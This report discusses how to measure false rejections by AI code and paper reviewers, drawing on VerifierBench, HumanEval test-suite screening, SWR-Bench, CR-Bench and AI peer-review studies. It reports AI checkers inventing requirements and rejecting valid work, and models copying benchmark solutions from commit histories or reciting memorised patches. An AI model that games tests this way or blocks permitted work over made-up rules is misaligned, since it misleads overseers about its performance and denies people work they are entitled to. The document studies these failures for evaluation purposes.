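| Author of the programs | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Reference solutions accepted | Cosmetic variants accepted | Alternative solutions accepted |
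|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 70.3% | 70.2% | 64.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 68.5% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 69.4% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 66.7% | 66.2% | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.5% | 96.3% | 59.0% | 59.5% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.4% | 83.3% | 53.2% | 55.5% | 57.9% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 23.0% | 23.8% | 20.2% |

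The cosmetic variants added little to the overall result. For all nineteen models, their acceptance rate was within 2.3 percentage points of the rate for reference solutions. Sixteen of the models accepted alternative solutions less often than reference solutions, and for GPT-6 Astra the gap was almost 13 points. Some tasks have more alternatives than others, so part of the gap may come from the mix of tasks. Cosmetic changes could also have more effect on a language model that reads the artefact than on a program that runs it.

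Most of the faulty programs, however, were so strict that a single reference solution would have exposed them. In detailed records for nine of the models, 87.9 to 96.0 percent of false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task, valid or not. One known-good solution per task is therefore a very effective first test.

Including several valid solutions to each task helps catch faulty programs that a single solution could miss. Yin and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra under four further conditions, with two agent frameworks and two levels of reasoning effort. Under each condition, 146 to 153 of its 222 programs accepted at least one valid solution, but 11 to 16 percent of those rejected another valid solution to the same task.

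Acceptance rates varied more by type of task than by type of variant. Averaged over the nineteen models, the programs accepted 79.2 percent of valid solutions in function-call tasks, 40.2 percent in code tasks and 27.7 percent in state tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's programs accepted 86.5 percent in function-call tasks and 23.0 percent in state tasks. At those rates, they would accept about 74 percent of a control set with four function-call tasks for every state task, and about 36 percent if the proportions were reversed. A team whose reviewer handles several kinds of work therefore needs correct examples of each kind and separate results for each.

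Acceptance rates also vary with the software surrounding the model. Claude Opus 4.8's rate rose from 67.7 to 75.8 percent when it wrote its programs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 56.8 to 32.3 percent in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. The frameworks differed in prompts, tools and reasoning settings, so the cause of these changes is unclear, but a control set needs to test the reviewer in the configuration the team uses.

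### Six checks on the test cases

A collection with thousands of solutions needs an efficient way to find wrong labels. Yin and colleagues labelled each solution based on the task's requirements and the change they had made to it. They then applied six checks that compare the labels with the original benchmark's checking program (the "source program" below).

| Check | What it involves |
|---|---|
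| Replay | Run the source program on every solution and compare its decision with the label |
| Repeatability | Run it again from the same starting state and see whether the decision changes |
| Provenance | Link each recorded decision to the exact solution and program version that produced it |
| Consistency | Look for solutions within a task that give the program identical information but have opposite labels |
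| Trivial reviewers | Confirm that the set exposes a reviewer that accepts everything, one that rejects everything and one that accepts only the reference solution |
| Mutation testing | Remove or change one condition in the source program and confirm that its decision on at least one solution changes |

The researchers resolved disagreements by going back to the task's requirements. They began with 267 tasks and dropped 45 because of faults in the original benchmarks. In 35 of these, the source program counted skipped tests as passes. In another five, the answer key conflicted with the rules on default arguments. The remaining 222 tasks all passed the six checks, and their solutions detected all 1,410 changes made for mutation testing.

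As Yin and colleagues acknowledge, agreement between a label and a program doesn't prove that either is right.

The check with trivial reviewers also gives a minimum standard for what a control set must contain. One good artefact per task exposes a reviewer that rejects everything. The set needs at least one valid variant to expose a reviewer that accepts only the reference solution, and a defective artefact to expose one that accepts everything.

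### Why the agents' own tests missed the fault

The agents in VerifierBench could test their checking programs before submitting them. To see why these tests had not revealed that the programs were too strict, Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty programs that GPT-6 Astra had written for 12 tasks. Each program imposed a condition that the task did not.

Eight of the programs had accepted the valid examples that the agent tried. One task was to fix faulty database queries in Django, a framework for building websites. The agent's program rejected any patch that changed a file named "__init__.py", a rule intended to protect the test files. But files with that name can also contain ordinary source code, and all four valid solutions in the benchmark changed one. The agent had tested its program with a patch to another file. The program accepted that patch and rejected an incorrect one and an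 empty one, so it seemed to work.

The same model, working in Claude Code, wrote a program for this task that protected the test files without banning the file name. It accepted all four valid solutions and still rejected all ten invalid ones, so in this case the ban had added false rejections without catching any more of the tested faults.

For the other eight programs, the agent never saw a valid solution pass. One program checked how an agent had handled a bank customer's credit card. Its list of permitted operations omitted a harmless query about the customer's past disputes. The task allowed this query and all nine valid solutions used it, so the program rejected all nine. The agent's own example didn't include the query, but it failed anyway because the agent had used up its allowance for running code. The agent admitted in its final response that it had not confirmed that a valid solution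 would pass.

The agents could run code in each task's environment up to 20 times, including runs for both exploration and testing. With low reasoning effort, they used all 20 runs on 4 of 127 state and code tasks in one framework and on 21 in the other. With high effort, they did so on 77 and 98 tasks, and the overall scores barely changed.

More tests of the same kind would not have revealed the ban on a file name, because an agent that believes a condition is necessary will tend to write valid examples that satisfy it. Invalid examples don't help either, because the program may reject them for breaking the unnecessary rule. Yin and colleagues selected these 16 programs because they had failed, so they explain the errors but don't show how common each one is.

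They recommend tracing every condition in a checking program back to the task's requirements and testing each condition with a solution that varies something the requirements leave open. They did not test this advice. It also offers a way to find useful alternative solutions for a control set. For a software patch, a team could vary which file the patch changes, the names of its new functions and whether it relies on default arguments.

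Reading through a check is unlikely to be enough to find the permitted solutions it fails to allow for. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted errors in lists of acceptable words and had language models review them. After subtracting the models' false alarms on correct lists, the detection rate was 30 percentage points for wrongly included answers and 9 for missing ones. A reviewer can see a wrong answer in the list but has to think of a missing one unprompted. Chen and colleagues don't claim the same difference for test suites, but a permitted solution that a check fails to allow for is a similar kind of omission.

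### Screening test suites with a known-good solution

Known-good artefacts can also keep over-strict checks out of use. Chen and colleagues had language models write test suites for HumanEval's 164 problems from the problem descriptions alone. They then ran each suite on the problem's reference solution and discarded any suite that rejected it.

They measured the effect on other solutions, sampled from two Qwen2.5 models and labelled with HumanEval+, a larger set of tests for the same problems. The pool had 1,560 correct solutions and 904 wrong ones.

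| Author of the suites | Correct solutions rejected, all suites | Correct solutions rejected, suites kept | Share of suites kept | Wrong solutions rejected, suites kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.9% | 4.3% | 34.8% | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.4% | 5.1% | 20.1% | 91.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.1% | 2.5% | 26.8% | 91.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.8% | 1.4% | 39.0% | 91.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79.1% | 0.7% | 21.3% | 77.0% |
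| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.9% | 0.0% | 13.4% | 85.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.6% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 54.2% |

Screening lowered the false rejection rate from between 58 and 95 percent to about 5 percent or less, but only 5 to 39 percent of the suites remained. (The paper's abstract gives the top of the starting range as 92 percent, but its table lists 95 percent for Mistral.)

A suite with no effective tests would also pass this screen, since it accepts everything, so Chen and colleagues also ran the surviving suites on wrong solutions. Most suites still rejected most of the wrong solutions, but Mistral's did not. Only eight of its 164 suites survived the screen, and two of those accepted every solution. Adding a known-wrong solution to the screen can catch such suites.

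These are small or old models, but newer ones have the same weakness. With reasoning turned off, suites by GPT-5.1 accepted 36 percent of the correct solutions, and suites by Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 44 percent. On a subset of 80 problems, turning reasoning on raised the figure for Opus from 49 to 79 percent. The figure for GPT-5.1 fell from 39 to 32 percent, which could be due to chance.

A model that writes over-strict tests may still be a good judge of individual solutions. Chen and colleagues compared the two abilities using the F1 score, which combines the share of correct solutions accepted with the share of accepted solutions that are correct. Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.90 when it judged solutions directly, but the test suites it wrote scored 0.59 on the same pool. A team that replaces a model's verdicts with tests written by the same model therefore needs to rerun the control set.

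Using more known-good solutions for screening did not help in this experiment. For Qwen2.5 14B, when screening used three solutions from the pool instead of one, the false rejection rate after screening rose from 1.3 to 2.4 percent and the share of suites kept fell from 23.8 to 21.3 percent. The extra solutions came from the same two Qwen models, so they may have added little variety.

A team can't use the same solution both to screen test suites and to measure over-rejection afterwards, since every surviving suite accepts that solution by definition. The team needs to reserve other good artefacts for the measurement.

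### Repairing a suite instead of discarding it

Many of the discarded suites contain useful tests with wrong expected answers. In a separate experiment with a stricter prompt, Chen and colleagues ran 164 suites by Qwen2.5 14B on the reference solutions. Thirty-four suites accepted the reference solution, 15 crashed or hit another runtime error, and 115 ran normally but rejected it because its output or behaviour differed from the expected result in the suite.

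Suppose a suite tests a function that returns the median of a list. It calls the function with the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and expects 2, although the median is 2.5. The input is useful because it would expose a program that mishandles lists of even length. The team repairs the test by replacing the expected answer with the reference solution's output for this input.

Chen and colleagues applied this repair to every wrong expected value and then screened the suites again. They never deleted a test, because deletion could have emptied a strict suite. For Qwen2.5 14B, the share of usable suites rose from 20.7 to 69.0 percent. The false rejection rate on other correct solutions rose from 1.0 to 3.6 percent, and the share of wrong solutions caught fell slightly, from 95.1 to 94.6 percent.

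Repair helped the other three models even more, multiplying the number of usable suites by 4.7 for Llama 3.2 3B, 6.9 for Llama 3.1 8B and 10.6 for Mistral 7B. In a new batch of Mistral suites, 43 percent of those that survived screening alone accepted everything, and the survivors caught 47 percent of wrong solutions. After repair, none accepted everything, and they caught all of the wrong solutions. The models had evidently chosen informative inputs but had often miscalculated the answers.

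Changing expected values can't remove an invented requirement. One HumanEval problem is to write a function that separates groups of brackets, and its description doesn't mention malformed input. A test suite written by Qwen2.5 14B required the function to raise an error on such input, so it rejected the reference solution. All the Qwen2.5 14B suites that still failed after the repair contained an invented requirement like this.

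The method needs a correct reference solution, which may be unavailable when the task is new. A hand-checked input-output pair can also screen a test suite, but it tests much less. If the reference is faulty, as 18 of HumanEval's original solutions were, repairing the tests to match it will copy its mistakes into them.

### Correct solutions by other models

The low false rejection rates after screening depended partly on the source of the correct solutions. Chen and colleagues collected a second pool of 1,781 correct solutions from three model families other than Qwen and ran the same suites on them.

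| Suites | Correct solutions by Qwen rejected | Correct solutions by other families rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, screened | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, repaired | 3.6% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, repaired | 3.5% | 12.3% |
| Mistral 7B, repaired | 5.9% | 16.1% |

The false rejection rate at least doubled in every row. Chen and colleagues conclude that the suites encode incidental properties of one implementation, and that solutions resembling it are more likely to pass. The second pool covered only 142 of the 164 problems, which may also have contributed to the increase. The rates are still far below those of the unscreened suites, but a control set written entirely by one model family would have understated the false rejection rate on other families' work by a factor of several.

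A team may find it easiest to generate good artefacts with a single model. If that model belongs to the same family as the reviewer, both may favour the same conventions. Chen and colleagues didn't test solutions written by people, but they expect these would raise the false rejection rate further.

### Could a reviewer accept a famous solution from memory?

A well-known solution may appear many times in a language model's training data. The model could then accept it because it is familiar, without checking it against the requirement. If so, the model's acceptance rate on well-known solutions would overstate how often it accepts correct new work.

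OpenAI found clear evidence that models have memorised reference patches. Its researchers had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in SWE-bench Verified, for up to 15 turns per task. Given part of a task description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that developers had added to Django's login code. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another patch word for word. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the patch, including its line numbers. All three models recalled such details for some tasks, but OpenAI doesn't report how many.

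This knowledge may also help models write code that passes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. The tests for one task required a parameter called "edit_only". While working on that task, the model wrote that Django might have introduced such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

None of these experiments asked a model to review the patch it remembered, so an effect of memory on verdicts is plausible but unproven. A model may still reject a solution it can recite. HumanEval's reference solutions have been public since 2021, yet GPT-4o rejected most of them under two of the three prompts in Jin and Chen's 2026 study, which suggests that familiarity offers limited protection against rejection.

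To test whether a reviewer relies on recognising familiar code, a team can change the requirement. The textbook version of binary search returns the position of any match in a sorted list. If the requirement asks for the first match, the textbook version is wrong for some lists with repeated values, and a slightly modified version is right. A reviewer that relies on recognition may accept the textbook version under both requirements, or reject the modified version because it looks unfamiliar. One such mistake could be carelessness, but repeating it across many famous algorithms and not across obscure ones would suggest that the reviewer is relying on memory.

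Reviewers with access to tools may be able to look up whether an artefact was accepted, even if they don't remember it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. A review agent could use the same histories to find out that the developers had merged the patch it was reviewing. A team should therefore remove later commits from the reviewer's copy and include good artefacts that have never been public.

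### A checklist for choosing artefacts

The evidence supports including several kinds of good artefact. The earlier example of a function that returns the largest number in a non-empty list can illustrate them:

| Artefact | Example | Error that it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary solution | A loop that keeps the largest number found so far | Rejecting everyday work |
| Solution in another style | Sort a copy of the list and return the last number | Treating one style as a requirement |
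| Unusual but permitted solution | Negate every number, find the smallest and negate it again | Treating unfamiliar code as wrong |
| Solution that resembles a known defect | Start with the first number as the largest, then begin the loop at the second | Reporting an off-by-one error that isn't there |
| Defective partner | Start with zero as the largest, which gives the wrong answer if every number is negative | Accepting anything that looks reasonable |

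A useful set contains both ordinary and hard items. Ordinary items show how the reviewer will behave most of the time. Hard items, such as changes that affect several files or depend on a long requirement, can reveal errors that short functions do not. It helps to decide which items are hard before running the reviewer, for example by the length of the requirement or the number of files. If the team instead labels items hard because its reviewer got them wrong, the reviewer is certain to do badly on them. Reporting results separately for the two groups prevents a change in the mix of items from looking like a change in the reviewer.

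**Good artefacts should come from several people and model families with different styles**, including those whose work the reviewer will receive. If one author supplies all the ordinary items and another all the hard ones, the team can't tell whether a difference in rejection rate comes from the author or the difficulty. The team can avoid this by asking two or more authors to solve some of the same tasks.

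The set should include correct solutions that are unusual but permitted. To find them, the team can list what each requirement leaves open and look for a correct solution that makes an uncommon choice. A few substantially different solutions are more useful than many cosmetic variants, and several versions of one function provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated functions.

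The set should include correct code that resembles known defects, because it can expose over-strict reviewers, much as XSTest's safe prompts expose over-cautious chatbots. One source is a project's bug-fix history, where the corrected version often looks much like the faulty one. Another is the reviewer's own past false alarms. These false alarms help check whether an update has fixed a specific error, but they belong in a separate group because they overstate how often the reviewer rejects good work in general.

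**Matched pairs.** For some of the good artefacts, the team should add a defective version written for the same requirement. A task in VerifierBench shows why. An agent had to change the location in a user's profile while leaving the name and email address alone. Checking programs by three models gave these results:

| Author of the program | Valid solutions accepted (of 6) | Invalid solutions rejected (of 18) |
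|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 6 | 16 |

The valid solutions alone show no difference between Claude Opus 4.8's program and Kimi K3's. The invalid ones show that Opus's program didn't properly check whether the name and email address had stayed the same. GPT-5.6 Sol's program rejected everything because it couldn't read the profile's format.

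## How is over-rejection measured when a reviewer writes comments instead of a verdict?

A checking program that returns "fail" on a valid solution has clearly rejected it. It is harder to tell whether a review agent that leaves four comments on a sound function has done so. Take the function that returns the largest number in a non-empty list, and suppose it works by sorting the list. A reviewer might write any of these comments:

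- "This crashes on an empty list." The requirement excludes empty lists, so the objection is false.
- "There is a spelling mistake in line 3." This is true but trivial.
- "A loop would be clearer than sorting." Some engineers would agree and others wouldn't.
- "This reorders the caller's list." If the requirement says to leave the list unchanged, and the tests checked only the returned number, this is a real fault that nobody had noticed.

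Only the comment about empty lists is clear evidence of over-rejection. The one about reordering means the function doesn't belong in the control set. The remarks on spelling and clarity matter only if someone treats them as reasons to reject the work.

### Three measures and their denominators

Suppose someone has decided which comments are false. Reviewer A wrote 40 comments on a control set of 20 functions. Eight are false, all on the same two functions. Reviewer B wrote ten comments. Five are false, each on a different function.

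| Measure | Calculation | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of artefacts with a false objection | good artefacts with at least one ÷ all good artefacts | 2/20 = 10% | 5/20 = 25% |
| False objections per artefact | false objections ÷ all good artefacts | 8/20 = 0.40 | 5/20 = 0.25 |
| False share of objections | false objections ÷ all objections | 8/40 = 20% | 5/10 = 50% |

Reviewer A wrongly criticises fewer functions, and its comments are more often right. Reviewer B gives engineers fewer false alarms to read.

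The share of artefacts that receive at least one false objection is the closest measure to the false rejection rate. The two are equal if any false objection blocks the work and nothing else does. This share tends to rise with the length of the review. If each comment has a 5 percent chance of being false, independently of the others, a review with two comments has a 10 percent chance of containing at least one false comment, and a review with eight has a 34 percent chance.

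The share of a reviewer's objections that are false indicates how far a reader can trust a single comment, but its denominator is the number of objections the reviewer makes. A reviewer can therefore lower the share by adding correct remarks about spelling, without removing any false objections. On artefacts with nothing to criticise, the share is 100 percent for any reviewer that raises any objection.

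### Five hundred pull requests that needed no changes

Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SWR-Bench*, collected 1,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project, from 12 popular Python projects. Human reviewers had asked for changes to 500 of them and for none to the other 500. The researchers took several steps to establish that the second group was clean:

1. They left out pull requests without review comments, so every clean one had received some discussion.
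2. Gemini 2.5 Pro read each discussion three times and listed the changes that reviewers had requested. The researchers kept a pull request only if the three lists agreed.
3. An algorithm called SZZ, which traces later bug fixes back to the change that introduced the bug, helped them remove pull requests with faults that the reviewers had missed.
4. They sampled the clean pull requests to resemble the others in size, so that a tool couldn't tell them apart by counting lines.
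5. Five graduate students checked a sample of 2,000, with two students per pull request, and settled disagreements by discussion. The final 1,000 come from this sample.

Zeng and colleagues count every comment on a clean pull request as false. On other pull requests, they count a comment as false if it matches none of the changes the human reviewers requested. This makes counting simple, but it puts all four kinds of comment from the earlier example into one category. A comment identifying a real bug in a clean pull request would count as a false positive, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that SZZ can miss bugs.

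The comparison covered seven tools, most of them with two or three different models. PR-Review with Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score and wrote 1.10 false comments per pull request. The worst combination of tool and model wrote 7.60.

These averages cover all 1,000 pull requests, but the published results for PR-Review with Gemini 2.5 Pro are detailed enough to separate the two groups:

| | Needed changes (500) | Clean (500) |
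|---|---|---|
| Comments | about 672 | about 649 |
| False comments | about 452 | about 649 |
| Comments per pull request | 1.34 | 1.30 |
| False share of comments | 67% | 100% (by definition) |

The tool commented almost as much on clean work as on work that needed changes, so review length was nearly useless as a sign of quality. A team also can't calculate a false rejection rate from an average of 1.30 comments, because the average doesn't show how many clean pull requests received none.

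A team that tracks only the share of comments that are false can miss a rise in their number. Zeng and colleagues ran PR-Review with Gemini 2.5 Flash ten times on each pull request and had the model merge the ten reports. This raised the share of requested changes that it found from 13.9 to 30.4 percent. Their scores imply that about 83 percent of comments were false both before and after, but the merged reviews contained more comments, so the number of false ones rose from about 0.65 to 1.4 per pull request.

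Most of these models date from 2025, so these figures may not hold for current ones. In the study, a more capable model did not necessarily produce fewer false alarms. GPT-5 found more of the requested changes than Gemini 2.5 Pro (35.9 percent versus 23.2 percent) but wrote about 2.0 false comments per pull request.

The researchers read 100 of PR-Review's false comments about how the code works. In 48 of them, the tool had missed something in the surrounding code. For example, it warned that unpacking a variable could cause an error, but the same change had created the variable in a form that was safe to unpack. Another 17 flagged a change as risky just because it was large, and 13 overlooked a project's conventions. Sixteen were too vague to act on, such as advice to "verify" new logic without naming a flaw. These vague comments waste time, but they may not make any claim that could be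 false.

### Signal and noise in CR-Bench

*CR-Bench* (2026) separates useful remarks from useless ones. Each comment is a bug hit, a valid suggestion or noise, and noise covers comments that are factually wrong, irrelevant to the change or insignificant. The benchmark's two main measures of comment quality are:

- usefulness rate = (bug hits + valid suggestions) ÷ all comments
- signal-to-noise ratio = (bug hits + valid suggestions) ÷ noise

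If an agent writes three bug hits, five valid suggestions and two noise comments, its usefulness rate is 80 percent and its signal-to-noise ratio is 4. When every comment falls into one of these three categories, each number determines the other, but the ratio makes differences between good agents look larger. If the usefulness rate rises from 90 to 95 percent, the ratio rises from 9 to 19.

*CR-Bench* proposes the ratio as a proxy for developers' trust, but it has two drawbacks as a measure of over-rejection. It counts true but insignificant remarks as noise, along with false accusations. It also doesn't show the total amount of noise, so an agent that writes twice as many useful comments and twice as many useless ones keeps the same ratio.

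The choice of artefacts matters even more. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tests eight review agents and Google's Gemini Code Assist on 584 pull requests, each with a known defect. The best agents found about a third of the known defects, and Gemini Code Assist found 8.1 percent. Because every pull request is defective, a usefulness rate from this set doesn't show how an agent behaves when there is no bug to find. PR-Review's results on SWR-Bench suggest that an agent may then comment on something else.

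### Unaltered papers in astrophysics and machine learning

A scientific paper is harder to certify as error-free than a small code change. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, therefore judged each objection separately instead of assuming that all were false. They took 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, planted errors in three copies of each and left a fourth unaltered. Twelve automated reviewers read the astrophysics papers, and eleven of them also read the machine-learning papers.

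GPT-4.1 extracted the clear objections, or flags, from each review of an unaltered copy, leaving out tentative points and those open to interpretation. It sorted the flags into four types, each with its own check:

| Type of flag | How the researchers checked it |
|---|---|
| Citations | Two language models from different companies read the cited paper, with a third to break ties |
| Numbers | GPT-4.1 turned the flag into a calculation, which then ran in Python |
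| Mathematics | A module with computer algebra and unit-checking software tested the claim |
| General issues | Three models from different companies read the paper and voted |

Each flag was ultimately classified as a confirmed issue, a false positive or ambiguous. The study's false-positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the total number of flags, including ambiguous ones.

Two small open-weights reviewers had the highest rates. The other nine systems were all below 9 percent on astrophysics. On machine learning, six of them were below 10 percent and three ranged from 11.5 to 22.7 percent. Objections to the mathematics were the least reliable. Across the leading systems, 30 percent of these objections were false on astrophysics and 67 percent on machine learning, compared with 3 percent of objections about general issues.

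The results for GPT-5.5 on machine learning show why such a rate needs careful interpretation. Zubeldia and colleagues gave the model either a one-sentence request for a referee report or nearly 6,000 words of detailed instructions.

| GPT-5.5, machine-learning papers | One-sentence prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 15 unaltered papers | 131 | 69 |
| False flags | 12 | 9 |
| False share of flags | 9.2% | 13.0% |
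| False flags per paper | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Planted errors caught in the other copies | 63.9% | 81.1% |

The detailed prompt caught more errors and produced a quarter fewer false flags, but the false-positive rate rose from 9 to 13 percent because the total number of flags fell by almost half. Zubeldia and colleagues explain that the detailed prompt roughly halved the number of general objections, which are rarely wrong, so the unreliable mathematical objections made up a larger share of the total.

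The false-positive rate also doesn't show how many papers received a false objection. Nine false flags could all concern one paper or be spread over nine. If each flag fell on one of the 15 papers at random, the expected share of papers with at least one would be 1 − (14/15)⁹, or 46 percent. With twelve flags, it would be 56 percent. By this estimate, a sound paper would be slightly less likely to receive a false objection under the detailed prompt, but the probability would be far above 13 percent under either prompt. The difference between nine and twelve false flags is also small enough to be due to chance.

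A low false-positive rate depends partly on the papers having real flaws. These were ordinary preprints that nobody had verified as good. Under the detailed prompt, 60 of GPT-5.5's 69 flags were confirmed or ambiguous and nine were false, a rate of 13 percent. If the papers had been better and only 30 flags had been confirmed or ambiguous, the same nine false flags would have made the rate 23 percent. With flawless papers, every flag would have been false and the rate would have been 100 percent. The rate can help compare reviewers on the same papers, but it isn't comparable to a false rejection rate on a control set.

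The share of false flags did not rise or fall steadily with the length of the instructions. Zubeldia and colleagues also tried a 471-word prompt that named the four kinds of error to look for and gave short examples. On astrophysics, 8.7 percent of GPT-5.5's flags were false with the one-sentence prompt, 17.1 percent with the 471-word prompt and 3.4 percent with the detailed one. Most of the additional false flags with the 471-word prompt were about mathematics.

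All of these figures depend on automated judges, which were much less reliable at identifying false objections than at matching comments to planted errors. The correlation between their votes was at least 0.90 when they decided whether a review had caught a planted error, but between 0.32 and 0.58 when they decided whether a general objection to an unaltered paper was false. A human checked the judges' decisions about planted errors for one paper and agreed with 127 of 132, but nobody made the same check for false positives. The mathematics check also came from Skepthical, a reviewer that the researchers had built and included in the comparison. That could favour Skepthical if it tends to make the same mistakes as its checking module.

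### Forty-five scientists and 2,960 criticisms

Experts can judge the comments. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists to assess reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The reviews contained 2,960 criticisms and came from the journals' human referees and from agents using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The agents read the same unrevised manuscripts as the referees and could make at most five criticisms per paper.

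For each criticism, a scientist from the relevant field answered up to three questions in order:

1. Is it correct and clearly stated?
2. If so, is it significant, marginally significant or not significant?
3. If it is at least marginally significant, does it come with enough evidence?

This order separates false objections from trivial ones, which SWR-Bench and CR-Bench do not do. It also doesn't require a list of known faults, so it avoids the problem that prevented Litvak from counting false positives in the study with 100 planted errors.

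| Reviewer | Criticisms judged correct | Average significance (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human referee | 92.3% | 1.39 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 |
| Lowest-rated human referee | 79.1% | 1.30 |

The AI reviewers were wrong or unclear in 14 to 18 percent of their criticisms, about twice as often as the best referee of each paper. Their correct criticisms were more significant on average, although the limit of five criticisms may have helped by forcing them to choose. The limit also reduced the number of incorrect criticisms. The top-rated referees made about ten criticisms per paper and GPT-5.2 made about four, so GPT-5.2 probably made slightly fewer incorrect ones per paper, roughly 0.6 against 0.8.

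The study also tests the assumption that an objection is false if no human raised it. About 26 percent of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review, but the scientists judged 81.8 percent of these correct. They judged 84.4 percent of the matched criticisms correct, and the difference could be due to chance. Counting every unmatched criticism as false would therefore have been wrong about four times in five. Unmatched criticisms are probably correct less often for SWR-Bench's clean pull requests, because these had already satisfied their reviewers, while the *Nature* manuscripts had not yet been through review. Even so, some of the comments counted as false in SWR-Bench may have been valid points that the human reviewers missed or chose not to raise.

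Experts also disagree about which criticisms are correct. Two scientists independently judged 908 of the criticisms and agreed on correctness for 85.8 percent. However, most criticisms are correct, so two people who usually answered "correct" would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for this and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.28. Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by such lopsided answers, was 0.82. Whether a criticism is trivial is much more a matter of opinion than whether it is correct, since the scientists agreed on its significance, rated at three levels, for 59.9 percent of the criticisms that both had judged.

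The work took 469 hours, or about seven minutes per judgement. At that speed, 100 comments on a control set of 20 papers would take an expert about 12 hours. A new version of the reviewer would write new comments, so the expert would have to start again.

Kim and colleagues measured the false share of objections on manuscripts that nobody had certified as good, so their study doesn't give a false rejection rate either. The four methods would also treat the same comment differently:

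| Comment | Zeng and colleagues, clean pull request | *CR-Bench* | Zubeldia and colleagues, unaltered paper | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False accusation | False | Noise | False | Incorrect |
| True but trivial | False | Noise | Confirmed issue | Correct, with low significance |
| Matter of taste | False | Valid suggestion or noise | Omitted or ambiguous | Depends on the expert |
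| Real fault that nobody had noticed | False | Probably a valid suggestion | Confirmed issue | Correct and probably significant |

### A rule for turning comments into a verdict

If every comment counted as a rejection, PR-Review could reject many clean pull requests over minor matters. A more useful rule is to count only objections marked as blocking:

1. The reviewer marks each comment as "blocking" or "optional". A blocking comment must name the requirement that the artefact breaks and point to evidence, such as an input that gives a wrong result or two passages that contradict each other.
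2. An artefact with at least one blocking comment counts as rejected, and one with only optional comments, or none, counts as accepted.
3. People check the blocking comments on good artefacts using the adjudication procedure described earlier.
4. The team reports the number of optional comments per artefact separately, because engineers still have to read them.

Suppose a reviewer writes 26 comments on 14 of 20 good functions, and marks three of the comments, on two functions, as blocking. If any comment counts as a rejection, the false rejection rate is 70 percent. If only blocking comments count, the rate is 10 percent, and the other 23 comments are optional, an average of 1.15 per function. The team should choose the rule before the run.

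SWR-Bench indirectly supports this approach. Zeng and colleagues had a language model classify each comment as functional (about the software's behaviour) or about maintainability (such as naming and structure). When they counted only functional comments, PR-Review's false comments with Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 1.10 to 0.52 per pull request, and those of the worst combination fell from 7.60 to 1.31. PR-Review also found 40.7 percent of the requested functional changes, compared with 23.2 percent of all requested changes. Zeng and colleagues recommend that tools present functional defects as mandatory and the rest as optional.

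If a reviewer doesn't label its comments, a person or another model that hasn't been told which artefacts are good can label them afterwards. In SWR-Bench, language models agreed with people about the type of a comment roughly as well as people agreed with one another. Deciding whether a comment should block the work may be harder, so the team should compare a sample of the model's decisions with an engineer's.

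If only blocking comments count as rejections, a reviewer that marks every comment as optional would accept the whole control set. The team should apply the same rule to defective artefacts and credit a catch only if a blocking comment identifies the defect. Asking the reviewer to mark its comments also changes the prompt, so everyday reviews need the same instructions. Even then, the false rejection rate won't include any harm done when an author changes sound code because of a mistaken optional comment.

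## How many artefacts are needed?

In the earlier example, the reviewer rejected 2 of 20 good functions, a false rejection rate of 10 percent. With another 20 functions of the same kind, it might have rejected none or five. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with a result. For 2 rejections in 20, the 95 percent interval runs from 1.2 to 31.7 percent.

### How the exact interval works

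These limits come from the Clopper–Pearson method, also called the exact method. Suppose the reviewer rejects each good function with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that it rejects two or fewer of 20 is:

(1 − *p*)²⁰ + 20*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹ + 190*p*²(1 − *p*)¹⁸

The probability of two or fewer rejections falls as *p* rises, and it reaches 2.5 percent when *p* is 31.7 percent. That value is the upper limit, because a reviewer with a higher rate would seldom reject so few artefacts. The lower limit, 1.2 percent, is the rate at which the probability of two or more rejections is 2.5 percent. If many teams ran such experiments and calculated their intervals this way, at least 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate.

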